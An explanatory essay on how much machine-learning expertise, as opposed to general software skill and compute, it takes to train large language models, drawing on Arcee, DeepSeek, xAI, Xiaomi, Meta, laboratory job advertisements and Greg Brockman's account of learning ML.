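The company skipped multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, because the run already contained so many new elements. It tried a way of splitting text that needed 29% fewer tokens for English, found no improvement in the resulting models, and went back to the ordinary method. Three days before post-training began, Atkins set aside a colleague's promising technique for making the model forget less of what it had learned, because nobody had tested it at scale.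 Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Atkins and has trained open models himself, told him that a good research lead would do the same.

Finally, Arcee paid other companies to do what it couldn't. Prime Intellect, which runs clusters, managed the chips and helped adapt the training code to them. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining text. For Trinity Large, this included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, mostly web pages that a language model had rewritten to be clearer or denser. Generating the synthetic data used up to 2,048 H100 chips at once.

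The technical report names 29 people from Arcee, 7 from Prime Intellect and 30 from DatologyAI, and its first two authors both work for Prime Intellect. DatologyAI's list includes two people who wrote an earlier study on improving a model by giving it better data near the end of training, a method Trinity used. So the thirteen people at Arcee had help from specialists in the areas where they were weak. A newcomer still needs this expertise but can get it from other companies, though few sell it. The $20 million may also understate the true cost, because DatologyAI had its own reasons to want the model to succeed.

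### Ten days of failed runs

The main run went wrong despite the preparation. According to Atkins, each attempt in the first ten days began well, with graphs much like those of Mini and Nano. After about a trillion tokens, the experts began to collapse. The program sent more and more tokens to some experts and few or none to others, and the loss stopped falling.

A mixture-of-experts model has a router, which scores every expert for each token and picks the highest. Left alone, it tends to favour a few of them. DeepSeek's remedy is to add a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises the bias of each underused one by the same amount. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this was part of the trouble. If the change always has the same size, the biases can never settle, and they keep jumping back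 and forth around the right value. With more experts, the jumps add up to a larger disturbance. The team replaced the fixed amount with

change in bias = λ × tanh(κ × (n̄ − n) / n̄)

where n is the number of tokens that the expert received, n̄ is the average for all experts, λ is the largest change allowed, and κ, which Arcee set to 2, controls how quickly the change approaches that limit. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If an expert receives twice the average, its bias falls by 0.96 × λ. If it receives 10% more than the average, its bias falls by only 0.20 × λ, whereas the old rule would have made the same change in both cases. The program also averages the changes over successive steps to smooth out noise.

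The team first tried three standard remedies, including a lower learning rate, but each helped only for a while before the collapse returned. With little time left on the cluster, it made six changes at once. One was the new rule, which it had tested only briefly and at very small scale. Several others came from published work, such as an extra penalty, already used by DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, for uneven use of the experts. The run recovered, and Trinity Large finished pretraining in 33 days without a loss spike. Nobody knows which of the changes was responsible, because the team had no time to test them separately.

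Only five of the six measures were working. The sixth, a small penalty on very large output scores, had no effect because a bug in the training code had set its strength to zero. The team switched it on partway through, when the scores kept growing, but had to use a hundredth of the planned strength because anything more made the run unstable. An ordinary programmer could have fixed the bug, but the sign of it was a slow rise in a number that means little to anyone who hasn't studied these models.

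The trial models, Mini and Nano, had not revealed the problem, apparently because they were less sparse. Each had 128 experts and used 8 for every token, or one in 16, while Large had 256 and used 4, or one in 64. Atkins partly blamed Large's sparsity. Arcee had tested its code, data and optimiser on the smaller models, but not the level of sparsity that seems to have caused the most trouble. A more experienced team might have first built a small model as sparse as Large, though Arcee had little time to do so.

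Other difficulties needed no knowledge of ML. A program that split long numbers into groups of three digits worked correctly but took minutes on documents with very long strings of digits, so the team rewrote it. Early versions of the standard training software didn't fully support the new B300 chips, and later versions ran slowly. The team found a good version by repeatedly halving the range they had to search, a routine programming technique. They also set an alarm to go off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step. Faulty chips kept interrupting the run until new firmware (the low-level software that controls them) reduced the errors.

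Much of the daily work probably took general software skill and systems engineering, as in other large runs. But Arcee came closest to losing its money over a collapse that neither would have fixed, because restarting from a checkpoint would have brought it back.

### How far Trinity Large stood from the frontier

Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, four times as much as GPT-3 and 14 times as much as GPT-NeoX-20B. This excludes post-training and synthetic text generation. Meta had budgeted 29 times as much for the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their figures, but their best models of early 2026 probably used considerably more than Llama 3, so Arcee used at most a few per cent of a leading laboratory's training compute.

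Arcee chose the base model of GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, as its target for Trinity Large. It knew this target would be out of date by the time it finished, but the work would take six months and nobody could guess what competitors would have by then. Trinity Large's base model reached roughly similar scores with about 40% as many active parameters. That is a good result for a first large run, though the open model that Trinity Large matched was already half a year old.

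Post-training suffered most, although it was the work Arcee knew best. Pretraining had used up most of the cluster time, so the company first released only a preview with light post-training. A later version, trained to reason at length before answering, was useful and near the frontier, but clearly behind Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models of early 2026. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital to build an open reasoning model* reports the scores from Arcee's own documentation. On PinchBench, which tests models as agents, the two were close, with Trinity at 91.9 and Claude at 93.3. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Trinity scored 76.3 and Claude 89.2, so Trinity got more than twice as many wrong.

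Arcee came closer to the best models of its time than EleutherAI had. Its staff may have been one reason, but it also had 14 times the compute, a company to prepare its data, and four more years of published methods. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

### The attempts nobody reports

Both teams quickly gained experience with large-scale training. EleutherAI went from its first models to 20 billion parameters in less than two years, and Arcee went from 4.5 billion to 400 billion in six months. By the time Arcee started Trinity Large, thirteen people had spent several months on Mini and Nano, which adds up to well over the two years of collective experience that Cottier thought a team needed. A small team seems able to gain that much experience during the project, if it can pay for the practice runs.

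Both teams included people with ML experience. Leahy had tried to rebuild GPT-2 before EleutherAI existed, and Arcee's staff had adapted language models for two years. The cases show that people who know some ML can learn to train large models, but they offer no direct evidence about good software engineers who know none.

Published cases are also likely to look encouraging, because a team that finishes a model has something to release and a reason to describe how it built it, while a team that runs out of money after several failed runs usually has neither. Suppose ten experienced teams and ten inexperienced ones each try to train a large model, and nine of the experienced teams succeed but only one of the inexperienced teams does. Outsiders will read about ten successes, one of them by an inexperienced team. They would read the same thing if only one inexperienced team had tried, so they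 can't infer from the published successes whether an inexperienced team's chance of success was one in ten or close to certain.

Cottier's survey found 13 models comparable to GPT-3 by September 2022. He concluded with 85% confidence that every publicly known one came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or from a collaboration with one. That supports the view that money and an established ML team help, but the survey can't show how many others had tried. Cottier asked Leahy about other attempts to replicate GPT-3. Leahy, who was well placed to know, named only two. Both had at least produced a model that people could examine, one Russian with 13 billion parameters and the other Japanese with 6.8 billion.

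Even a successful project's failures can be hard to see. The summary of Arcee's technical report says that all three Trinity models finished without a loss spike. The failed runs appear only later, though Arcee deserves credit for including them. If the six changes hadn't worked, the company might not have had the time or money for another attempt, and it might never have published a report.

Sponsors and investors filter these examples further by choosing teams that look competent. CoreWeave approached a group that already had working code, and Arcee's investors were backing a company with paying customers. A fairer test would count how many succeeded among everyone who obtained enough chips to train a large model. Google's research programme, the French state agencies and the cloud companies must know whom they gave chips to, but none of the evidence here includes such a count.

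## Newcomers that reached the frontier and rich firms that fell behind

EleutherAI and Arcee both finished well behind the best models of their day, so neither project shows whether a newcomer could reach the frontier. DeepSeek came much closer. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer, backed the company from its start in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well on reasoning tests as a version of OpenAI's o1 from the month before.

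The graduates whom many people credited with catching up with OpenAI for about $6 million had more experience than those people assumed, and the $6 million covered only a small part of the work. Their case therefore doesn't show that ML expertise and money are minor barriers.

### DeepSeek's young staff

In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the people behind V2, the model the company released that May, were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. None had returned to China from abroad. In 2023 he had said that a company with short-term goals was right to hire people who already had experience, but he thought experience mattered less in the long run (Fortune, 2025).

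One of the young researchers came up with multi-head latent attention, one of the company's best-known inventions. A Transformer writing a long text has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory. DeepSeek's method compresses them to between 5% and 13% of their usual size. The researcher had studied how others had modified attention and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team around the idea, and the team took months to make it work. Liang said that anyone on the staff could use the training cluster without asking permission, so a junior employee with a good idea could test it immediately.

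Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, doubted that the staff were so inexperienced. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, for the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers and found 211. They then compared the citations of those 211 with those of the people OpenAI credited on o1. The h-index in the table is the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each.

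| Group | Median citations | Average citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 249 | 1,059 | 7 |
| The 31 people on all five papers | 501 | 1,554 | 10 |
| OpenAI's o1 authors | 338 | 4,403 | 6 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central staff were better published than their counterparts at OpenAI. But the comparison is partly circular. They chose these 31 researchers because they had written all five DeepSeek papers, which had been collecting citations for up to a year. Those papers could be as many as five of the ten behind the group's median h-index. The Hoover Institution reported in a June 2026 update that the median citation count for all authors had risen from 249 to 681, and attributed the rise partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work.

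OpenAlex also seems to mix up the records of people who share a name. It lists Liang as having spent several periods in the United States, although ChinaTalk describes his background as entirely Chinese. The institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital and a fuel cell manufacturer. Such errors may help explain why Zegart and Johnston found American affiliations for 49 of 201 authors, although Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. Visits may also help explain the difference, because 31 of the 49 spent only a year in the United States. More than half of the 201 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions.

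In any case, citations don't measure experience training large models. The same 31 people are named on the papers for a 67-billion-parameter model in January 2024, the 236-billion-parameter V2 in May, and the 671-billion-parameter V3 in December. They were young, but if each spent only half of those eleven months training models, together they gained about 14 years of experience, seven times the minimum Cottier thought a core team needed.

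A person can apparently gain this experience quickly. According to Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by ChinaTalk, people in AI considered Sholto Douglas one of the most important contributors to Google's Gemini when he had been in the field for only a year and a half.

### What $5.6 million paid for

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The report states that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or small experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries.

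Zegart and Johnston mention expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars, about 90 times as much. These estimates presumably include the cost of the chips DeepSeek used for all its work. ChinaTalk reports a guess by Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, that the company had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips.

Denain and Wu's figures allow a rough estimate of what the compute for developing V3 alone cost. If the final run's share of the total was between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, the total was between $25 million and $58 million. Few start-ups could afford that, but it is very little by the standards of the leading laboratories.

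DeepSeek also had to work with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. Slow links especially hinder mixture-of-experts models such as V3. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training framework and a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline and lets each chip process one piece of data while sending another. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and programmed them partly in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions.

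The engineers also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An 8-bit format can represent only a few values, so if one number in a large matrix is far bigger than the rest, a scale that fits it will round many of the small ones to zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an unusually large value affects the rounding only within its block, and added up the results at higher precision. This work needs systems engineers to make it fast and ML researchers to judge how much rounding a model can tolerate. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories had done such optimisation well.

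Even so, V3 was cheap mainly because its recipe needed less than a tenth as many FLOP as the largest Llama 3, not because its chips ran faster. Training took about 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the chip time gives roughly 330 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, less than the 400 trillion that Meta achieved with Llama 3. Without the engineering, a sparse model on slow links would probably have run much slower.

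### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek has since trained a larger model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. The company estimates from reasoning tests that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months, and it found V4 slightly worse than the leading closed models as an agent. Developers are more likely to overrate their own models than to underrate them, so V4 was near the frontier rather than at it when it appeared. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on the model that followed in September, emphasises lower running costs and describes the model as a starting point for further scaling.

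By then DeepSeek was solving problems that had no published answer. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its result to a set of numbers that passes through the whole network. A published design called hyper-connections widens this into several parallel streams and lets every layer mix them:

X′ = B × X + the layer's own result

X holds the streams before the layer, X′ holds them afterwards, and B is the matrix that mixes them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in networks with many such layers. If each B makes the numbers 10% larger, sixty layers make them about 300 times larger.

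The remedy was to allow only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to one. Such matrices can't increase the overall size of the streams, no matter how many are applied one after another. To produce one, the program makes every entry positive, then does 20 rounds of dividing each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. Spotting the fault and choosing this constraint took ML expertise. Engineers then had to make the method efficient, partly by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them.

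Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. He estimated that weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute the best Chinese methods needed compared with the best foreign ones, and that getting less out of their data doubled it again. On his figures, a Chinese laboratory needed four times as many chips for the same result and had a harder time getting them.

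### Training on a rival's answers

American companies offer distillation as another explanation for DeepSeek's progress. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and legitimate when both models belong to the same company. For V4, for example, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The dispute is over distilling a rival's model in violation of its owner's terms of service.

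In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free ride" on American laboratories. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

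In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, in an advisory (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies claimed that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

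Outsiders can't check much of this. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later report that both companies relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's newest model. According to the article, nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove it, and Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's charges when Liu (2026) reported on them in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls it already supported. Still, two companies and three agencies have made broadly similar claims, so it would be strange to assume that nothing happened.

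It is harder to tell how much distillation could explain. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, which is less than 1%. Even if every exchange had produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 billion, or one token for every 22,000 that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. But post-training needs far less text, and these exchanges reportedly targeted Claude's reasoning. A moderate number of good worked solutions could save a team a lot of trial and error at that stage. Anthropic could also count only the activity it had detected on its own service.

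Distillation therefore replaces some of the research judgement in post-training, because the rival has already worked out what a good answer looks like. A team doesn't learn from it how to train with 8-bit numbers or keep 2,048 chips busy. In the podcast that Schneider and Hauser published, Fanelli made a similar point about theft. He thought someone who stole GPT-4 would have the product without the process behind it, and he expected the thief to fall behind again very quickly.

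A company that depended on distillation would also tend to stay behind the companies whose models it distilled. DeepSeek does trail by a few months, but a company with fewer chips that learned only from published papers would probably trail too. A sudden loss of access to those models would be a better test of dependence. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. But according to sources cited by IBTimes UK, the Chinese companies switched to OpenAI's models, so this doesn't show how they would do without distillation.

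### Founders who had done the work before

Unlike DeepSeek, Elon Musk's company xAI began in 2023 with experienced people. Most of its dozen founders came from laboratories such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. Some had developed methods that xAI needed. Jimmy Ba had co-invented the Adam optimiser, and Greg Yang had helped invent μP.

xAI also had an unusually large amount of compute. By its own account, it built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis in 122 days. Finding a building, supplying it with power and cooling, and connecting that many chips takes money, construction skill and systems engineering, but very little knowledge of ML. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it was among the leading models of the time.

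xAI had both experienced founders and a large supply of chips, so we can't tell from its result how much each contributed. Critics say Grok 3 used unusually large amounts of compute for what it could do. If they are right, the founders' experience helped xAI use a huge cluster within two years of starting, but much of the rest of the result came from the cluster's size.

Fanelli discussed two other companies whose founders had left large laboratories. Some of the people at Mistral, a French start-up, had co-written Meta's first LLaMA paper, and he considered their model better than LLaMA for its size. He was less impressed by Anthropic, whose Claude models he judged at the time to have reached the level of GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. He thought the benefit of hiring people from large laboratories depended on what they had worked on there. An engineer who ran the cluster and a researcher who chose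 the data would bring very different knowledge to a new company, even if both came from the same laboratory.

### Xiaomi's late start

Xiaomi is best known for phones, household devices and, more recently, electric cars, but in September 2026 its MiMo models led rankings of open-weight models. At first sight, this looks like the strongest evidence that general engineering skill is enough to build frontier AI, since a company with no history in the field overtook several that worked only on AI.

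But Fuli Luo, who heads the MiMo team, used to work at DeepSeek. She is one of the 31 people whom Zegart and Johnston found listed on all five of its early papers. She had therefore taken part in the company's progress from its first language model to R1, and could tell a new team which of DeepSeek's experiments had been worth running.

Her arrival can't explain everything. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model, with 7 billion parameters, in April 2025, and she didn't announce that she had joined until that November. Xiaomi's engineers could also read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, as Arcee's did. Free access to the field's best published recipes and an experienced leader would both have helped, though someone who has already done the work mainly saves a company time. Liang had said in 2024 that technology had no secrets but that replicating it took time and money.

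Xiaomi's lead is also only among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models may still be some way ahead.

### Meta before and after its recruits

Meta fell behind despite having money, chips and engineers. It had trained the largest Llama 3 model with little lost time, but Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, was a disappointment, and Meta lost its lead in open-weight models to Chinese competitors.

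A shortage of compute doesn't explain this well. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was better than every other open model, including the largest Llama 3, which had taken 11.6 times as much compute to train. V3 came out five months later, so DeepSeek could use newer methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would account for a factor of 2.1 over five months and leave a factor of 5.5 unexplained. Even at the top of their range, 50 times a year, a factor of 2.3 would remain.

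Some of that gap comes from Meta's deliberate choice of a dense design for Llama 3, in which every parameter helps process every token. Meta chose it because dense models are easier to train stably. DeepSeek took the riskier mixture-of-experts design and had people who could make it work. Deciding which risk to take, months before the result is known, requires research judgement. Meta's engineers could have trained either design at enormous scale, but fast and reliable training doesn't make up for a less efficient design.

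Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded in the summer of 2025 by putting Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new laboratory. Zuckerberg also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals with famously large pay offers. The laboratory released the first of its Muse Spark models in April 2026.

The new staff were not the only change. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of what the extra chips could have done. Doubling the training compute raises a model's capability score by

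0.168 × ln 2 = 0.12

The frontier rises by 0.55 a year on the same scale, so doubling compute is worth about two and a half months of progress. If Meta caught up by much more than that, better methods, data or judgement would probably have to account for the rest. However, the slope of 0.168 is uncertain, and capital spending is a poor guide to training compute because Meta also needs chips for advertising and for serving its users.

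Comparing Muse Spark with Llama 4 would exaggerate what the recruits achieved. Any competent laboratory should produce a much better model after a year, because it can adopt what others have published. The relevant measure is how far Meta trailed the best models before and after the hiring, on the same version of the same index, since scores from different versions aren't comparable. Even that wouldn't separate the recruits' effect from the effects of the chips and the reorganisation.

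### Which cases isolate expertise

| Company | Prior ML expertise | Software and systems strength | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Few senior hires, but a core group that trained a series of large models together | Exceptional, down to low-level programming of the chips | 2,048 chips for V3, and many more in total | R1 close to the frontier in early 2025; V4 three to six months behind by its own estimate |
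| xAI | Founders from leading laboratories | Built a very large cluster unusually fast | 100,000 chips in its first large cluster | Grok 3 among the leading models of early 2025 |
| Xiaomi | Team led by a former DeepSeek researcher | Large engineering company, mostly in consumer devices | The budget of a large company | Led open-weight rankings in September 2026 |
| Meta to mid-2025 | An established research group, though some LLaMA authors had left | Among the strongest anywhere | 16,384 chips for Llama 3 | Llama 4 disappointed |
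| Meta from mid-2025 | The same group plus recruits from rivals | Much the same | Sharply higher capital spending | Muse Spark models in 2026 |

The comparison between DeepSeek and Meta in 2024 comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise, because DeepSeek trained the better model with far less compute. It also suggests that strong engineering isn't enough, since Meta had that too. But DeepSeek was unusually good at both ML and systems engineering, and its training recipe would have been much less useful without the code to run it. Distillation from American models may also have helped, although the published accusations don't show how much it contributed to V3.

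Meta's two periods are easier to compare in one respect, because much of the company's engineering stayed the same while its researchers changed. But its spending changed too, so the comparison can show at most that the recruits contributed more than the extra chips plausibly could have. xAI and Xiaomi provide even weaker evidence. Both companies acquired experienced people and large resources at nearly the same time, and nobody knows how xAI would have done with the same cluster and inexperienced founders.

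None of these companies tried to reach the frontier with software engineers who had never studied ML. DeepSeek's graduates are the closest example, but they came from top universities and joined a company with 10,000 A100 chips, a founder who had studied AI and still wrote code himself, and a series of smaller models to practise on.

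## Whom the laboratories hire and what they pay

No company covered so far tried to build a frontier model with software engineers alone, but the leading laboratories have hired many of them. According to Anthropic's late-2026 careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no prior ML experience. About half have PhDs, and others never went to college. Engineers co-author every paper the company publishes, often as first authors. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews, and promises them as much say in the company's direction as anyone else.

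"Technical staff" includes many people who don't train models. Anthropic's *Join our team*, a list of vacancies from March 2026, includes five openings with "pretraining" in the title and about two dozen for people who work on apps, the platform for outside developers and the company's own business software. An Android developer, for example, can do the job without ever having trained a model. The case for general software skill would be strong if half of the people who train Claude had learned ML on the job, but a figure for all technical staff doesn't show that.

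Anthropic's figure could mean that few of the people who train its models lacked prior ML experience, or that half of them did. If 60 of every 100 technical employees work on products and infrastructure, and 48 of those 60 had no prior ML experience, then only 2 of the 40 who train models could have lacked it, or 5%. If the newcomers to ML were instead spread evenly across the company, 20 of the 40 would have lacked it.

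The half of Anthropic's staff with no machine-learning experience were not necessarily ordinary programmers. A physicist with a PhD who has never trained a model would count in that half as well as in the half with PhDs, and would have spent years designing experiments and deciding which noisy results to trust. Anthropic values this experience. Its job advertisements, including *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), describe AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science.

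In 2019, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* that a quarter of the team mainly used software skills, a quarter mainly used ML skills, and half did a mixture. Three quarters of the team therefore needed ML for at least a good part of their work. He was describing what people did at OpenAI, not their backgrounds. The company had no commercial product yet, so app developers can't have inflated the software share.

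Both statements come from recruitment pages, where a company has a reason to choose facts that encourage good engineers to apply. Individual job advertisements are somewhat better evidence, because a company that misstates what a job needs will waste its staff's time on unsuitable applicants.

### What the advertisements ask for

Both laboratories ask for the most ML experience in pretraining research. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, from January 2026, lists a master's degree or PhD in computer science, ML or a related field, along with familiarity with large-scale ML. It also accepts a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so the higher degree may be a preference. The higher degree was still listed in June, in Built In's *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* mentions no degree and instead asks for people who have already contributed to major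 training runs of language models, experience that university courses don't provide.

Anthropic advertises for people to keep those runs going in San Francisco (*Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*) and London (*Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*). Applicants need either practical experience of training large language models or deep expertise in the software and distributed systems involved. OpenAI wants applicants for *Training Performance Engineer* to have run distributed jobs on many GPUs or on a supercomputer and to understand how a training program is built. For *Software Engineer, Platform Systems*, whose team writes the software that finds slow and faulty machines during training, OpenAI asks for knowledge of hardware, operating systems and networks but does not mention ML experience.

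Anthropic asks for more machine-learning experience from its researchers than from the engineers who build their tools. For *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)*, a research post in reinforcement learning, it asks for industry experience in ML research, but not for degrees or publications. For the RL Engineering team, which builds the systems that such researchers use, it asks for at least four years of software engineering and treats experience of training language models as a bonus. Anthropic also wants people who study reward models to have a research record in the subject, but makes ML research experience optional for the engineers who build their tools.

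OpenAI's job advertisements divide in much the same way. For the *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* role, the company asks for strong ML engineering skills and research experience. For the *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* role, it asks for a strong generalist who has worked on some layer of ML infrastructure and can quickly learn the rest.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is an exception. The engineer will do ML research, designing coding tasks, building reward signals and running training experiments on frontier models. But Anthropic asks mainly for excellent programming and for rigour in designing and interpreting experiments, and lists reinforcement learning as a bonus. This is likely because the reward has to capture what good code is, which an experienced programmer already knows. Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning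 Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, a similar job that trains Claude for office work, does call for strong ML experience. Programming knowledge is less helpful there for judging the model's answers.

Inference work, which means running a finished model for users, requires the least machine-learning expertise. Anthropic asks that applicants for its *Staff + Senior Software Engineer, Inference* role have significant software experience, particularly with distributed systems, and want to learn about ML systems.

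Perhaps the most welcoming advertisement for a newcomer is Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*. Anthropic asks for significant software experience and an interest in learning about ML research, and the sample projects include comparing the efficiency of two Transformer designs. However, Anthropic keeps this advertisement open permanently and receives many applications, so it can choose people with far more than the minimum. At any laboratory, when hundreds of people apply for a post, experience listed as optional may still decide who gets it.

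The laboratories mostly ask for ML experience for jobs that involve choosing methods or experiments. They ask for software or systems engineering experience for jobs that involve building and running the systems, and expect the people they hire to learn the ML.

### How an engineer learns ML

Brockman was one of the people who had to learn machine learning. He had been an engineer at the payments company Stripe, and his software skills were immediately useful at OpenAI. Before the company could train a program to play the video game Dota 2, he had to connect the game to the training code without access to the game's source code.

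He nevertheless felt he was missing a lot, because he could see problems only as software problems. He sometimes struggled with a hard engineering problem that his colleagues could have avoided by changing the ML slightly. An organisation full of engineers like him would get a lot done, but its staff wouldn't know how much of that work was unnecessary.

In July 2017 Brockman tried an ML project of his own, training a network to imitate human players, but it went badly. He sometimes couldn't tell which version of the code an experiment had used, or needed to compare a result with one from the previous week that he hadn't saved properly. He also kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results. A colleague used his code as a starting point for one of the bot's skills, then found a way to do better without it. Brockman did no more ML on the bot project.

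He tried again in November 2018, when he set aside three months to build a chatbot. He worked through the language parts of OpenAI's course for its trainees, and programmed and trained two small language models, an LSTM and then a Transformer. He also read papers line by line until he understood them.

He learned most from changing someone else's model. He had trained GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, further on conversations, and it became painfully slow when it wrote long messages. He fixed this by saving intermediate results so that the program didn't recompute them for every new word. Without saved results, a program that writes 100 words one at a time has to process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 words instead of 100. The change affected every part of the model, and he threw away several attempts that had grown too complicated to follow. It took him a few days, and by the end he understood how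 the whole model fitted together.

After the three months he was ready for a real project, and by six months he could make progress without constantly meeting new concepts. At nine months he called himself competent but not a master, and he still needed experience with choosing a network's starting values and a learning-rate schedule. Bad choices of either can ruin a large training run, so after nine months he had published knowledge and some practice, but little of what a team needs to decide how to train a frontier model.

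Brockman thought most good programmers who know the mathematics could become ML engineers. He had seen in OpenAI's training programmes that engineers with a solid grasp of linear algebra and probability could do so after a few months of studying alone. In 2022, in *It's time to become an ML engineer*, he again said that engineers with no ML background could contribute from the day they joined, and that great engineers could contribute as much as great researchers. But he was less optimistic than before, because he had seen only about half of the engineers who entered the field succeed. Those who did were happy to be wrong, and didn't push solutions that others resisted until they knew the field well enough to judge.

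He didn't define success or say how many people he had in mind, so his estimate of half is only an impression. It is still a useful warning from someone who was trying to recruit engineers. A company that hires twenty engineers to learn ML should perhaps expect ten to succeed, and can't easily predict which ones.

He also had unusual advantages. As a co-founder he could spend three months on something that might fail, and when he began his first real project, two of OpenAI's best researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, agreed to advise him. He thought people needed experts around them eventually, but not at the beginning. A start-up made up entirely of beginners would have no experts to turn to.

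### Why ML code can run and still be wrong

Good programmers find ML harder than they expect mainly because of hidden bugs like those that spoiled Brockman's first project. Someone testing a payroll program can check it by working out an employee's pay by hand, but nobody can work out by hand what a trained model's parameters should be. Training also tends to hide mistakes. The optimiser lowers the loss as far as the faulty program allows, so the loss usually falls even when part of the code is wrong.

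Some bugs make results look better than they should. A language model must not have access to the token it is predicting. If an off-by-one error exposes that token, the model soon learns to copy it, and the loss drops towards zero. This looks like success to a beginner, but anyone who knows the scaling literature will be suspicious, because in DeepMind's formula the loss cannot fall below about 1.69.

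Other bugs make the model slightly worse, and these are harder to catch. Suppose a correct program would have reached a loss of 2.00, and a bug raises this to 2.05. The curve has the normal shape and the difference is only 2.5%. But in DeepMind's formula, the part of the loss that training can remove has risen from 0.31 to 0.36, and at the best split between parameters and text this part shrinks in proportion to

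C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

where C is the training compute. A correct program could therefore have reached 2.05 with 1/2.6 of the compute, so the bug has wasted more than 60% of it. No error message appears, and a team with nothing to compare against would probably never find out. Hugging Face discovered its faulty random seeds only because it had an earlier run to compare with.

A silent bug can also lead researchers to a false conclusion. When Brockman's colleagues remarked on how hard it was to learn from human play, he had to tell them that his poor results were probably due more to him than to the problem. If he had been a trusted researcher, the team might have abandoned a good idea because of a mistake in the code.

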